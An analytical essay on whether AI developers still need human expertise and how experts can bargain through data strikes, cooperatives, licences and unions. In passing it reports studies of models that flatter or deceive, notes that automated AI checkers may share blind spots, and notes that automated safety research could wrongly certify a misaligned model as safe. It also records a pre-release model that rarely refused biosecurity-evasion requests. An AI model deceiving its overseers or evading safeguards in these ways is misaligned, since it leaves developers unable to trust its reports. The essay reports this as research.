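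Tenants also pay for trust. Most cannot tell a sound legal argument from a merely plausible one, so they hire someone with a reputation to lose. A free model that is right 95 times in 100 may be worth little to a tenant who can't identify the five wrong answers and could lose their home by relying on one.

These protections are weaker than they look. The lawyer in the example now spends an hour and a half on each case instead of five hours, so could take more than three times as many cases. Unless lower fees bring in that many more tenants, the town will need fewer housing lawyers, and those who remain may have to compete on price. If the law allowed it, an AI company could also accept liability for its advice or insure against mistakes.

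Licences and liability also protect whoever signs the document, who may not be the person who taught the model. A newly qualified lawyer with an AI assistant can sign as validly as the specialist whose rubrics trained it. The specialist keeps an advantage only where clients or courts have reason to want his or her own judgement.

Knowledge of local context is scarce in a more personal way. A lawyer may know how one judge treats late filings, or which landlord always settles, and no general model will have learned it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Huckman and Pisano's finding that heart surgeons' performance was partly specific to the hospital where they operated. Such knowledge makes a surgeon hard for that hospital to replace, but it is worth less to other hospitals, so an AI developer that sells to thousands of them has little reason to pay for it.

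## Whether stronger models still need people's knowledge

An AI developer will pay for a person's knowledge only if it can't improve its model as cheaply without that knowledge. Early language models learned almost everything from text that people had written, but developers now produce much of their training material with models and ordinary computer programs. This weakens the first condition for lasting leverage, which is that the developer still needs something from the contributor.

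### Training without new human examples

Synthetic data is training material that a model writes. A developer with 500 real eviction cases can have a model produce 50,000 variations, throw out the faulty ones and train on the rest. The variations contain no new housing law, but they give the model more practice applying the law it has seen. A model can also train on its own answers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied AI agents that correct bad behavior in other models, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Of the 1,601 training methods the agents devised, 74 percent used text that the model being corrected had written.

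In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, bringing its safety score to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. Two older projects on other models used roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers and more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The contrast is somewhat unfair because the unfinished model had already had some training in good behaviour, and the older projects were also teaching their models to be helpful.

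When a program can check a model's answers, nobody has to show the model how to do the task. The developer supplies a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and the program marks the model's attempts without an expert's rubric. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from about 16 to 71 percent on an American maths competition this way, without studying worked solutions at that stage, though people had still written the problems.

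In self-play, a model competes against itself or sets its own exercises. A 2025 system called Absolute Zero Reasoner had one model invent programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. Its 7-billion-parameter version improved by about ten points on average across maths and coding tests. The method needs a reliable way to check answers. Without one, as when interpreting a lease, two copies of a model could agree on a mistake.

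When no program can check an answer, developers can have another model grade it. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write conversations that might lead a model to misbehave and to score its behavior. A model can also write the scoring guide. Researchers at Scale AI did this for medical questions in 2025, and the model they trained scored up to 28 percent better than one trained with a single overall rating. The guides were based on existing reference answers, so the medical knowledge came from earlier work. The developer didn't have to pay a doctor to write each guide.

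### AI agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether developers still need people to devise training methods. They chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can behave against its developer's intentions, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read published research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

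For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on the task. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent. At $150 an hour, a researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing for the training itself.

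The contest favoured the agents, who could revise a method after every result, while the researchers could not improve the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. A second comparison is more relevant to bargaining. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. If an idea makes no difference to the result, the developer has no reason to pay for it.

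The agents relied on researchers' knowledge, which they found in published papers. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues had the agents skip the initial reading of the literature, they closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, though this was a single trial. The researchers had no way to charge for this use of their published work.

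*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that agents could outperform human researchers on another open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Both studies gave the agents a score to improve, and people chose the tests used to calculate it. That choice mattered because methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tuned to a single test did not carry over to others.

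### How one stock of questions ran out

Expert-written tests become less useful as models improve. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part, in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent by midyear. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent, or 40 of the 41 problems.

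Few people can write such problems, and even they make mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that, of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven in June. The remaining problems can no longer show which of two leading models is better, so a developer has little reason to commission more of the same kind, even though the skill to write them is as rare as before. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham had already written that the usual kind of benchmark, made of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours, was obsolete.

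Epoch AI's next test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), needed less from experts. It consists of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most significant and difficult. Nobody had to write answers, because none were known. Models submit their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, and the computing cost more than $220,000. By 29 October, AI systems and people had solved 17 in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

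Computers have taken over some of the marking of research mathematics too. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that by August the company had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade and published a Lean proof of each. An expert still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and Epoch AI asked Bloom to do this for the statements that AI had translated. But that is much less work than writing the questions, solving them and marking every answer.

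### What a model cannot work out for itself

A model can't learn a fact through practice if it has no means of deducing it, such as last week's ruling by a local rent tribunal or the lowest price a supplier would accept. OpenAI needed facts of this kind to test whether a model could predict the outcome of biology experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of collecting 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Published results would have been a poor test, because the model might have read them. The academics could therefore supply information that no textbook could, but only until they published their results.

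If a new fact is public, a model can look it up, and the money goes to whoever controls the data feed. Private facts are harder to replace, but they often belong to an employer or are covered by a confidentiality agreement. Experience is even harder to look up. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little evidence of learning from one game to the next. If models become able to learn this way, one that handles 10,000 tenancy disputes could learn from more outcomes than any lawyer sees in a career.

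Developers also can't deduce what people like. To find out how blunt users want a chatbot to be, a company has to ask them or watch what they do. But any thousand typical users will tell it much the same thing as another thousand, and people give this information away whenever they rate an answer or rephrase a question. A developer can therefore depend completely on human preferences without having to pay anyone for them.

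Experts are needed more for tasks without checkable answers. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on real projects from freelancing platforms with a human version. Burnham suggests building tests on the ways professions already judge their members, such as seeing whether an AI can publish a law review article. Editors and reviewers would then judge the AI's work, probably as part of their existing jobs.

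### A test of research judgement

Choosing which research to pursue is one of these tasks, since nobody can carry out every proposal to find out which was best. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then assembled 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher, and asked models to pick that one.

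Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match that choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 had solved 88 percent of FrontierMath's hardest problems, so being good at problems with checkable answers evidently doesn't make a model equally good at choosing between research projects.

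The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and the gap between models and people is more certain than the ranking of the models. The answer researchers preferred also counts as the right one, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Nobody has yet carried out the proposals to check whether the researchers' choices were right.

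The labels were hard to get right. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues used only post-discussion scores that the researchers felt strongly about, and it rose further when they dropped close calls. A lab that pays one expert for a quick opinion may therefore get little for its money. It would do better to pay several experts to discuss their judgments, which suits a small standing panel more than a large pool of contractors on hourly tasks.

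### Leverage over evaluation

Evaluation data consists of questions, scoring guides and expert judgements that a developer uses to test a model rather than train it. Nicholas Vincent, who writes the Data Leverage Blog, argues in *Evaluation Data Leverage* (2025) that this data gives small groups of specialists unusual power. He points out that a few people can test a vacuum cleaner, but a research assistant for every field needs testers from every field. If the experts in one field organised and refused to take part, nobody could measure how well AI performed in that field.

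Thorough testing is expensive, which adds to experts' bargaining power. Vincent roughly estimates that it would cost $700 million to have experts write reports on a tenth of the topics in English Wikipedia, to compare with an AI's. That assumes 700,000 reports that take five hours each, at $200 an hour. Having a second expert check each topic would double the cost.

A small group can also have more leverage over testing than over training. If ten people remove their writing from a training set with ten million contributors, the model hardly changes. But those ten may be the only true experts in some speciality, and *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) argues that developers encounter more such groups as they sell general models into more fields. Vincent accepts that labs will use synthetic data to depend less on the public, but he expects this to shift leverage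 towards data that is still scarce.

Suppose a model for heart clinics would earn $10 million if specialists had tested it but only $4 million if they hadn't, because many clinics would not trust an untested model. If one association represents all the specialists clinics trust, it could ask for half of the $6 million difference, or $3 million. If an older public test would satisfy enough clinics to bring in $8 million without the specialists, the difference would shrink to $2 million and the association's half to $1 million. If a second association offered an equally credible test, the two might undercut each other until the fee barely covered their time.

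Vincent expects professions such as medicine and law to benefit most, because they have organisations that can bargain for them. Ordinary office workers rarely have such organisations, and their employers can turn existing records of their work into tests without asking them. He also thinks this leverage "waxes and wanes", peaking just after companies release a new kind of product that nobody knows how to test.

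FrontierMath shows how a test can lose its value. OpenAI funded the test and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Within months of GPT-5.4's record, the problems were nearly useless for comparing the best models. A developer can also train on a test once it no longer needs to keep the problems secret. Vincent notes that nothing in a document marks it as evaluation data, so experts who negotiate only over the use of their work for testing may end up supplying training data as well.

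Some evidence suggests that a small group of evaluators can change what a developer does. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that one version without its outer layer of safeguards rarely refused requests for help with evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio influenced safety rather than pay, however, and the versions with full safeguards had refused all along. Its influence also depended on OpenAI choosing to give outsiders access to the model.

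Tests that compare AI with unaided humans need work done without AI, and people who can prove they worked that way may become scarcer. *AI in math*, from Epoch AI, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Vincent suggests that proof might require webcams or screen recording, so experts could charge more by accepting closer surveillance.

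### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking AI's work will limit what companies can safely do with it. Computers keep making the work itself cheaper, but a person who checks it still needs time and experience. They write the cost of a human check as

cost of checking = hourly wage × time until the result is clear ÷ checker's experience

Suppose an AI designs a footbridge for $5. An engineer with an experience rating of 1 would need 20 hours to be sure of the design, so an engineer with a rating of 2 needs 10. At $150 an hour, the second engineer's check costs $1,500. If the construction company would have to pay for a collapse and values the check at $4,000, it will hire the engineer, who could charge up to $400 an hour. If the company expects to escape most of the blame and values the check at $800, it will skip it.

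Society may need checking that no company wants to pay for. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will do as little checking as possible if they don't bear the cost of failures, and they propose liability and insurance rules to prevent this. Such rules would also give expert checkers more bargaining power, and without them, experts could gain very little from being the bottleneck.

Companies will also be tempted to have one AI check another. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in a hundred designs. A checker who independently misses one mistake in ten lets one through. A similar model with the same blind spots might let eight through, yet the company's records would show that every design passed a check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI safety, where automated research could convince a developer that a badly misaligned model is safe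 even if none of the agents intended to deceive anyone.

The company has a reason to pay human checkers only if they catch errors that the AI checker misses. These workers also face the Codifier's Curse, since every correction they record can train the next AI checker.

### Needing people without needing any one of them

People who argue that AI will always need humans often don't say which humans. A developer may need a cardiologist to review a test, but if 20,000 cardiologists could do it, each can charge only the usual hourly rate.

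| What the developer needs | Who can supply it | One person's bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to checkable problems | Increasingly, its own models | Very weak |
| Typical users' preferences | Millions of people | Very weak, since most give them away |
| Recent public facts | Publishers and platforms with a feed | Weak, unless that person owns the feed |
| Private facts | Whoever holds them, often a company | Strong if that person may sell and rivals don't know them |
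| Credible tests in a narrow field | Perhaps a few dozen specialists | Strong if the specialists act together |
| A check that the law requires | Anyone with the right licence | Moderate, and weaker the more people hold the licence |

Models still need people's knowledge for some tasks, but this mostly gives bargaining power to a small number of people. Bloom chose all 68 Erdős problems himself, and OpenAI needed seven academics for its biology test. Testing a model across medicine would probably take hundreds of specialists, but not hundreds of thousands. Developers also need people's preferences, which involve far more people but give each of them almost no power. Even if human knowledge remained essential to AI, most people might have nothing to sell that a developer could not get from someone else.

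### If juniors stop learning

How many people can check AI's work in twenty years depends on how many are learning to do that work now. Beginners learn to judge a contract or a set of accounts partly by doing the routine parts beside someone experienced. Catalini and colleagues call it the Missing Junior Loop when firms give those parts to AI and stop hiring beginners.

Ide shows that skills can decline even if beginners keep their jobs. In his model, a novice ends up as skilled as the expert they work for. Automation lets the best experts manage with fewer novices, so some novices move to weaker experts and later have less to pass on. They can't pay to stay, because they have no savings and can't use know-how as security for a loan. They can only exchange their labour for learning, and automation has made it less valuable. Output rises at first but can then grow more slowly than it would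 have without automation.

The effect can reverse if AI saves experts so much time on supervision that each can take on more projects and therefore more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits the more pessimistic case, since employment has weakened for juniors in exposed occupations. But no study has yet tracked whom the displaced juniors go on to learn from, so this part of the argument is still mostly theoretical.

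A shortage of successors could raise established experts' pay. Suppose a profession has 100 people who can check AI's work, and each year five retire and five juniors qualify. If only two qualify each year, 70 will be left after ten years. If clients still spend the same total on checking, each of the 70 will earn 43 percent more. Each will also have more leverage, but 30 fewer people will have any, and most of the gain will go to those who trained before AI took over the routine work.

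High pay would also encourage employers to find substitutes. Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice, in which AI generates realistic cases for beginners to work through. If that worked well, the profession could recover and the shortage would end; otherwise, companies would have more reason to build AI checkers or skip checking.

### How long the remaining need could last

AI companies expect to need fewer people in their own research soon. Lermen (2026) cites forecasts from two of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit when investors believe such forecasts. Still, Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from very hard to nearly solved in less than a year, so the 17-point gap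 in research judgement could also close quickly.

Models could improve at mathematics unusually easily because a computer can mark any number of attempts for almost nothing. To train a model's research judgement, a lab would have to buy labels from the researchers it hoped to do without, or wait to see which projects succeeded. In fields where outcomes take years to appear, such as drug safety or bridge design, the wait could protect experts for a long time. But the same delay makes it hard for experts to prove that their judgement is better than the AI's, and a client who can't tell the difference may choose whichever is cheaper.

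## Data strikes, cooperatives and unions

A developer may need a profession's knowledge but not any particular member's, so most contributors can gain leverage only by acting together. Some have tried withholding data, which takes little organisation. Others have formed or joined groups that bargain for them.

### Withholding data or giving it to a rival

In a data strike, people jointly withhold or withdraw their data. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* presents this as an addition to boycotts and politics, the two usual ways of influencing a large company. People can also redirect their data to a competitor, which is called "conscious data contribution". A few campaigners favour data poisoning, or feeding a system misleading material, but this is ethically and legally doubtful.

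People join a data strike by withholding their data from a company, even if they keep paying for its products. For example, a chatbot subscriber might turn off the setting that lets the company train on their conversations. Cancelling the subscription but leaving ten years of blog posts open to the company's crawlers is only a boycott.

The sheer size of training sets makes strikes difficult. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how a language model's error falls as it trains on more text. They found that the part of the error caused by limited data is proportional to

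(amount of data)^(−0.28)

This means a strike needs a very large share of the data to do much harm:

| Share of the data withdrawn | Rise in the error caused by limited data |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 91% |

The model's total error rises by less than this, because part of that error has other causes, such as the model's size. If one person in a hundred withdrew everything they had written, the developer would probably not notice.

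Redirecting data to a competitor can achieve more than withholding it, and with fewer people. Suppose a large developer has 100 units of data, a smaller rival has 10, and contributors move one unit to the rival. The large developer's data-related error rises by only 0.3 percent, while the rival's falls by a noticeable 2.6 percent. However, the contributors must also stop the large developer from using its copy of the data.

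The formula assumes that the missing text is much like the text that remains, which is often untrue of specialist knowledge. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 2,000 explain how to repair an unusual kind of ship's engine. If the engineers who wrote those documents withdraw them all, the developer loses two-millionths of its data and its general test scores stay the same, but its model may lose almost all its information about those engines. This would give the engineers leverage only if the developer cared about ships, for example because it sold the model to shipyards.

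### What website opt-outs cost a model

Website owners have come closest to a data strike on a large scale, mostly without coordinating. A file called robots.txt lets them ask automated crawlers to avoid some or all of their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced these requests across 14,000 web domains. Between 2023 and 2024, owners used robots.txt to fully restrict at least 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the collection.

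*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested how much performance models lose when developers respect such requests. The researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the material that owners had closed off by January 2025. Leaving it out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research fell when the researchers excluded the major publishers.

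This would make sense if general knowledge appears many times on the web but detailed research findings appear in only a few places. If a medical publisher opts out, only summaries of its studies may remain.

The models in the experiment were very small, and larger ones may absorb more from rare sources, so the loss could be greater for a leading developer. But robots.txt is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Like the EU opt-out, it doesn't affect copies already made, and it gives the choice to whoever runs the site. The biomedical scientists whose findings made the difference in the experiment generally can't opt their work out on a publisher's website, or opt it back in if they want AI models to learn from it.

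### What QuitGPT achieved

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app.

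The campaign's own count of its supporters rose from 1.5 million around the beginning of March to four million in June, and later to 4.5 million. Most of them may never have cancelled anything. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the count includes signatures, social media shares and app data. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) likewise says an earlier figure of 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to leave or shared the boycott. In an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, fewer than one for every twenty supporters they claimed.

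Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use:

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined QuitGPT | 4.5 million | Organisers |
| Cancelled subscriptions | More than 200,000 | Organisers |
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 295% in a day | Sensor Tower |
| US daily users, 1 March | Down 2% on the previous week | Sensor Tower |
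| Worldwide daily users, 2 March | Up 3% in a day | Sensor Tower |
| Weekly users, late February to December | From 900 million to 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

The 295 percent rise in uninstalls (the organisers put it at almost 600 percent) can still represent a small share of users. If one user in a thousand normally deleted the app each day, a 295 percent rise would mean about four in a thousand. US daily users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday, but most of that fall was probably the usual weekend dip, since a day later they were only 2 percent below the previous week.

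Even if the organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is right, OpenAI lost very little money. It had more than 50 million paying consumers in late February, so the cancellations would be about 0.4 percent of them. At $20 a month, they would cost the company $48 million a year. By December it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, although that total, unlike the February figure, includes business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

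OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the company had expected to reach a billion users earlier in the year, but attributes the delay to stronger competition. Some users may have switched to competitors in protest, but nobody has distinguished them from those who preferred another product.

The clearest effect was on Anthropic. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1 percent of it had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. As with redirected data, a small share of a large company's users can make a big difference to a smaller company. But the boycott does not explain all of the increase, since Claude's US downloads had already risen 37 percent on the day Anthropic lost its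 contract.

Nobody has measured whether QuitGPT deprived OpenAI of useful training data. It probably did not, because the departing users shared no particular skill and hundreds of millions of others stayed. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* wondered whether non-paying users who leave help OpenAI by reducing its computing bill.

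The organisers say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to staff that he had mishandled the deal. If so, the campaign may have had more influence through embarrassment than through lost subscriptions or data. The campaign also showed how easily people can switch chatbots. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* attributes this to conversations being mostly text, which users can export. It recommends that people opt out of training by default and try several products so they are ready to switch. Easy switching makes it easier for people to join a campaign, but also to return to the product they left.

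### How a data cooperative works

A data cooperative is an organisation owned by its members that holds or licenses their data on terms they decide. It has someone who can sign a contract on behalf of all its members, which a boycott usually lacks.

Suppose 5,000 physiotherapists form a cooperative to license their treatment notes after removing patients' details. Each pays a small joining fee and gets one vote, however many notes they contribute. They give the cooperative the exclusive right to license the notes for three years. The members elect a board, which finds buyers and negotiates with them. The members might vote to allow the notes to be used in rehabilitation software but not in insurance decisions, and to charge again if a buyer trains a successor model.

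A cooperative pays its costs and divides what is left among its members. If it has 5,000 members, earns $500,000 a year and spends $200,000 on staff, lawyers and secure storage, each member gets $60 a year. With 500 members and an income of $50,000, it could not cover the same costs. A cooperative therefore needs either a very large membership or data that buyers cannot find elsewhere. Having a say in how companies use their notes may matter more to most members than the payment.

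Cooperatives are also attractive when one person's data reveals something about others. In *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site and exposes relatives who never agreed to it. They argue that individual consent cannot deal with this problem, but that members of a cooperative can decide together. Their argument holds only for relatives who join the cooperative.

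Nicole and colleagues acknowledge that cooperatives have been slower to take hold in the digital economy than elsewhere. They include case studies written by the organisations' own founders and executives. These show how the founders want a cooperative to work, but a sceptic would want audited accounts before concluding that a cooperative can support its members.

### Marketplaces and trusted intermediaries

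The Mozilla Data Collective, which opened in November 2025, resembles a cooperative in its aims but is a marketplace. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), it hosts hundreds of datasets in more than 300 languages, including Romansh newspapers from Switzerland and oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. Each contributor chooses the terms for its own dataset and can share the data freely, ask for credit, limit use to research, restrict access by region or request payment.

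Its founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, describes the organisation as a "mission-locked British social enterprise". It started with a $10 million commitment from the Mozilla Foundation. Contributors keep all of any fee they charge, and people who download the data pay a separate fee towards running costs. In June 2026 the system for setting prices and paying contributors was not yet available, so the start-up money shows that a foundation supports the idea but not that contributors can earn a living from it.

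Controlling a dataset on the site does not make contributors joint owners of the site or commit them to act together. Two groups with recordings of the same language can set their own prices and undercut each other. Lewis-Jong says the aim is to encourage collective bargaining. Shared rules and visible terms could help groups find one another, but the groups would still have to agree not to compete.

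The collective grew partly out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project to which more than half a million volunteers have donated speech recordings. As generative AI spread, some communities that had donated recordings began to ask who was benefiting. Many of their languages are scarce online, which can strengthen their bargaining position if enough potential customers speak them. Developers won't pay a lot for the recordings without that expected demand, and the scarcest languages often have the fewest speakers.

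In *Sectoral Data Bargaining*, RadicalxChange, a foundation that campaigns for shared control of data, proposes trusted data intermediaries that would either negotiate on behalf of many people or build models from their pooled data. It worked with an arts organisation, artists and lawyers on rules for managing a dataset of UK choir recordings. It is also developing a tool with the OpenMined Foundation that would let news organisations, or a body representing them, control who may train on their articles. Both projects have produced designs for governing data but no figures yet on what a developer will pay.

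RadicalxChange also wants everyone to have the right to leave an intermediary. This protects members from a board that ignores them, but it makes the group's threat less reliable, because a buyer can wait for members to leave or offer them reasons to. A fixed commitment of two or three years, like the physiotherapists', would be a reasonable compromise.

### Collective licences

A collective licence lets a user copy many owners' works for a single fee, which a rights society then divides among them. Radio stations have paid for music this way for decades because they could not negotiate with every songwriter. In 2024 the German music society GEMA proposed a version for AI under which companies selling music generators would pay 30 percent of their net income. Like the housing lawyer's royalty, the fee would continue as long as the product earned money.

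A collecting society can charge only for uses that legally require permission. A Munich court strengthened GEMA's position in November 2025 by ruling in its favour in a suit against OpenAI over song lyrics. If the court had found that OpenAI needed no licence, GEMA would have had no permission to withhold, even if it represented every songwriter in Germany.

| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | What the group can withhold | Main weakness |
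|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Pooled data | Outsiders may sell similar data |
| Data marketplace | Each owner of a dataset | Nothing as a group | Owners compete on price |
| Collective licence | A society acting for rights holders | Permission to copy | Worthless where copying needs no permission |
| Union contract | The union and the employer | Labour | Binds only employers who sign |

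### What writers and actors agreed in 2026

Unions have a major advantage over groups that hold only data because their members can stop working. In 2026 the unions for Hollywood's writers and actors each negotiated a four-year contract with the studios, but the two contracts have quite different terms on AI.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept the AI protections it had won in 2023 and added a rule on training. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial system that generates material, it must tell the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment for writers, but it cannot block the licence or require the studio to pay (WGA, 2026).

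Notice is still useful because writers can't object to a studio licensing a script if they don't know about it, and a record of past licences would help the guild decide what to demand in 2030. But a studio that received $10 million for licensing 2,000 scripts would meet this requirement even if it only listened to the guild and kept all the money.

RedShark News (2026) suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI terms for help with their health plan. The plan should receive at least $321 million more over the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The guild says only that health was a central aim. If there was a trade, it may have been sensible, because the plan was short of money and no one knew how much training rights would earn. According to Screen Daily, about 90 percent of voters approved the contract, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared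 with about 9,000 after the 148-day strike in 2023.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on how studios use AI in productions. Its contract covers synthetic performers, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as performers that generative AI creates without replicating a specific actor. Studios agreed not to cast one in a role that a union member could play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. Producers must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer meets this standard.

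If the union and the studio can't agree, the union can go to arbitration. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* quotes a provision that damages need not be limited to what a human actor would have earned. If damages were capped at, say, the $5,000 an actor would have earned, a studio would risk little by using a synthetic performer and waiting to see whether the union complained. Without that cap, it might owe far more than it saved. However, the test is vague, and the union won't know how strong it is until an arbitrator has decided a case.

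Union members approved the contract with 91.4 percent in favour, Screen Daily (2026) reported. The contract doesn't require the studios to find out whose performances a model learned from or to remove anything from its parameters. The actors can therefore enforce the terms even when a studio uses a model that has already learned to imitate acting. The contract doesn't protect them from a producer outside it who makes a film with no union members.

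SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials also bars advertisers from training AI on performers' data without consent, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was only indicative, so it tested members' willingness to refuse without starting a refusal. The test was still useful because actors can withhold a scan by not turning up, whereas a writer cannot withhold a script the studio already owns.

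Less famous workers have won more modest terms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that casino workers in the Culinary Workers Union secured advance notice of new technology. Unions that represent most of an industry's workers tend to win such terms more easily, but only about 10 percent of U.S. workers belong to a union. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told the outlet that without legislation unions have to fight "contract by contract, court by court".

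These unions bargain with employers, as did the journalists who won a share of *Le Monde*'s AI revenue. An AI developer that employs none of a profession's members loses no labour when they strike. Unions can still affect the developer indirectly by limiting what employers may sell to it or how employers may use its products.

### The case for bargaining over information

Vincent and colleagues want similar bargaining to spread well beyond unions, to researchers, journalists, online communities and anyone else whose information goes into AI. Their argument has six steps:

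1. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero.
2. People have been able to earn money from producing it only because something held back that competition. Examples are copyright, secrecy, public funding, monopoly and the difficulty of extracting useful lessons from a mass of material.
3. AI makes it much easier to extract those lessons, including the ideas and facts in a work that copyright does not protect.
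4. The benefits then go mainly to whoever has the capital to exploit public information, and other people have less reason to produce or share it.
5. Regulation and open AI models cannot solve this by themselves.
6. Organisations that producers trust could hold information and release it on negotiated terms, which would restore some of the income and give producers a say in its use.

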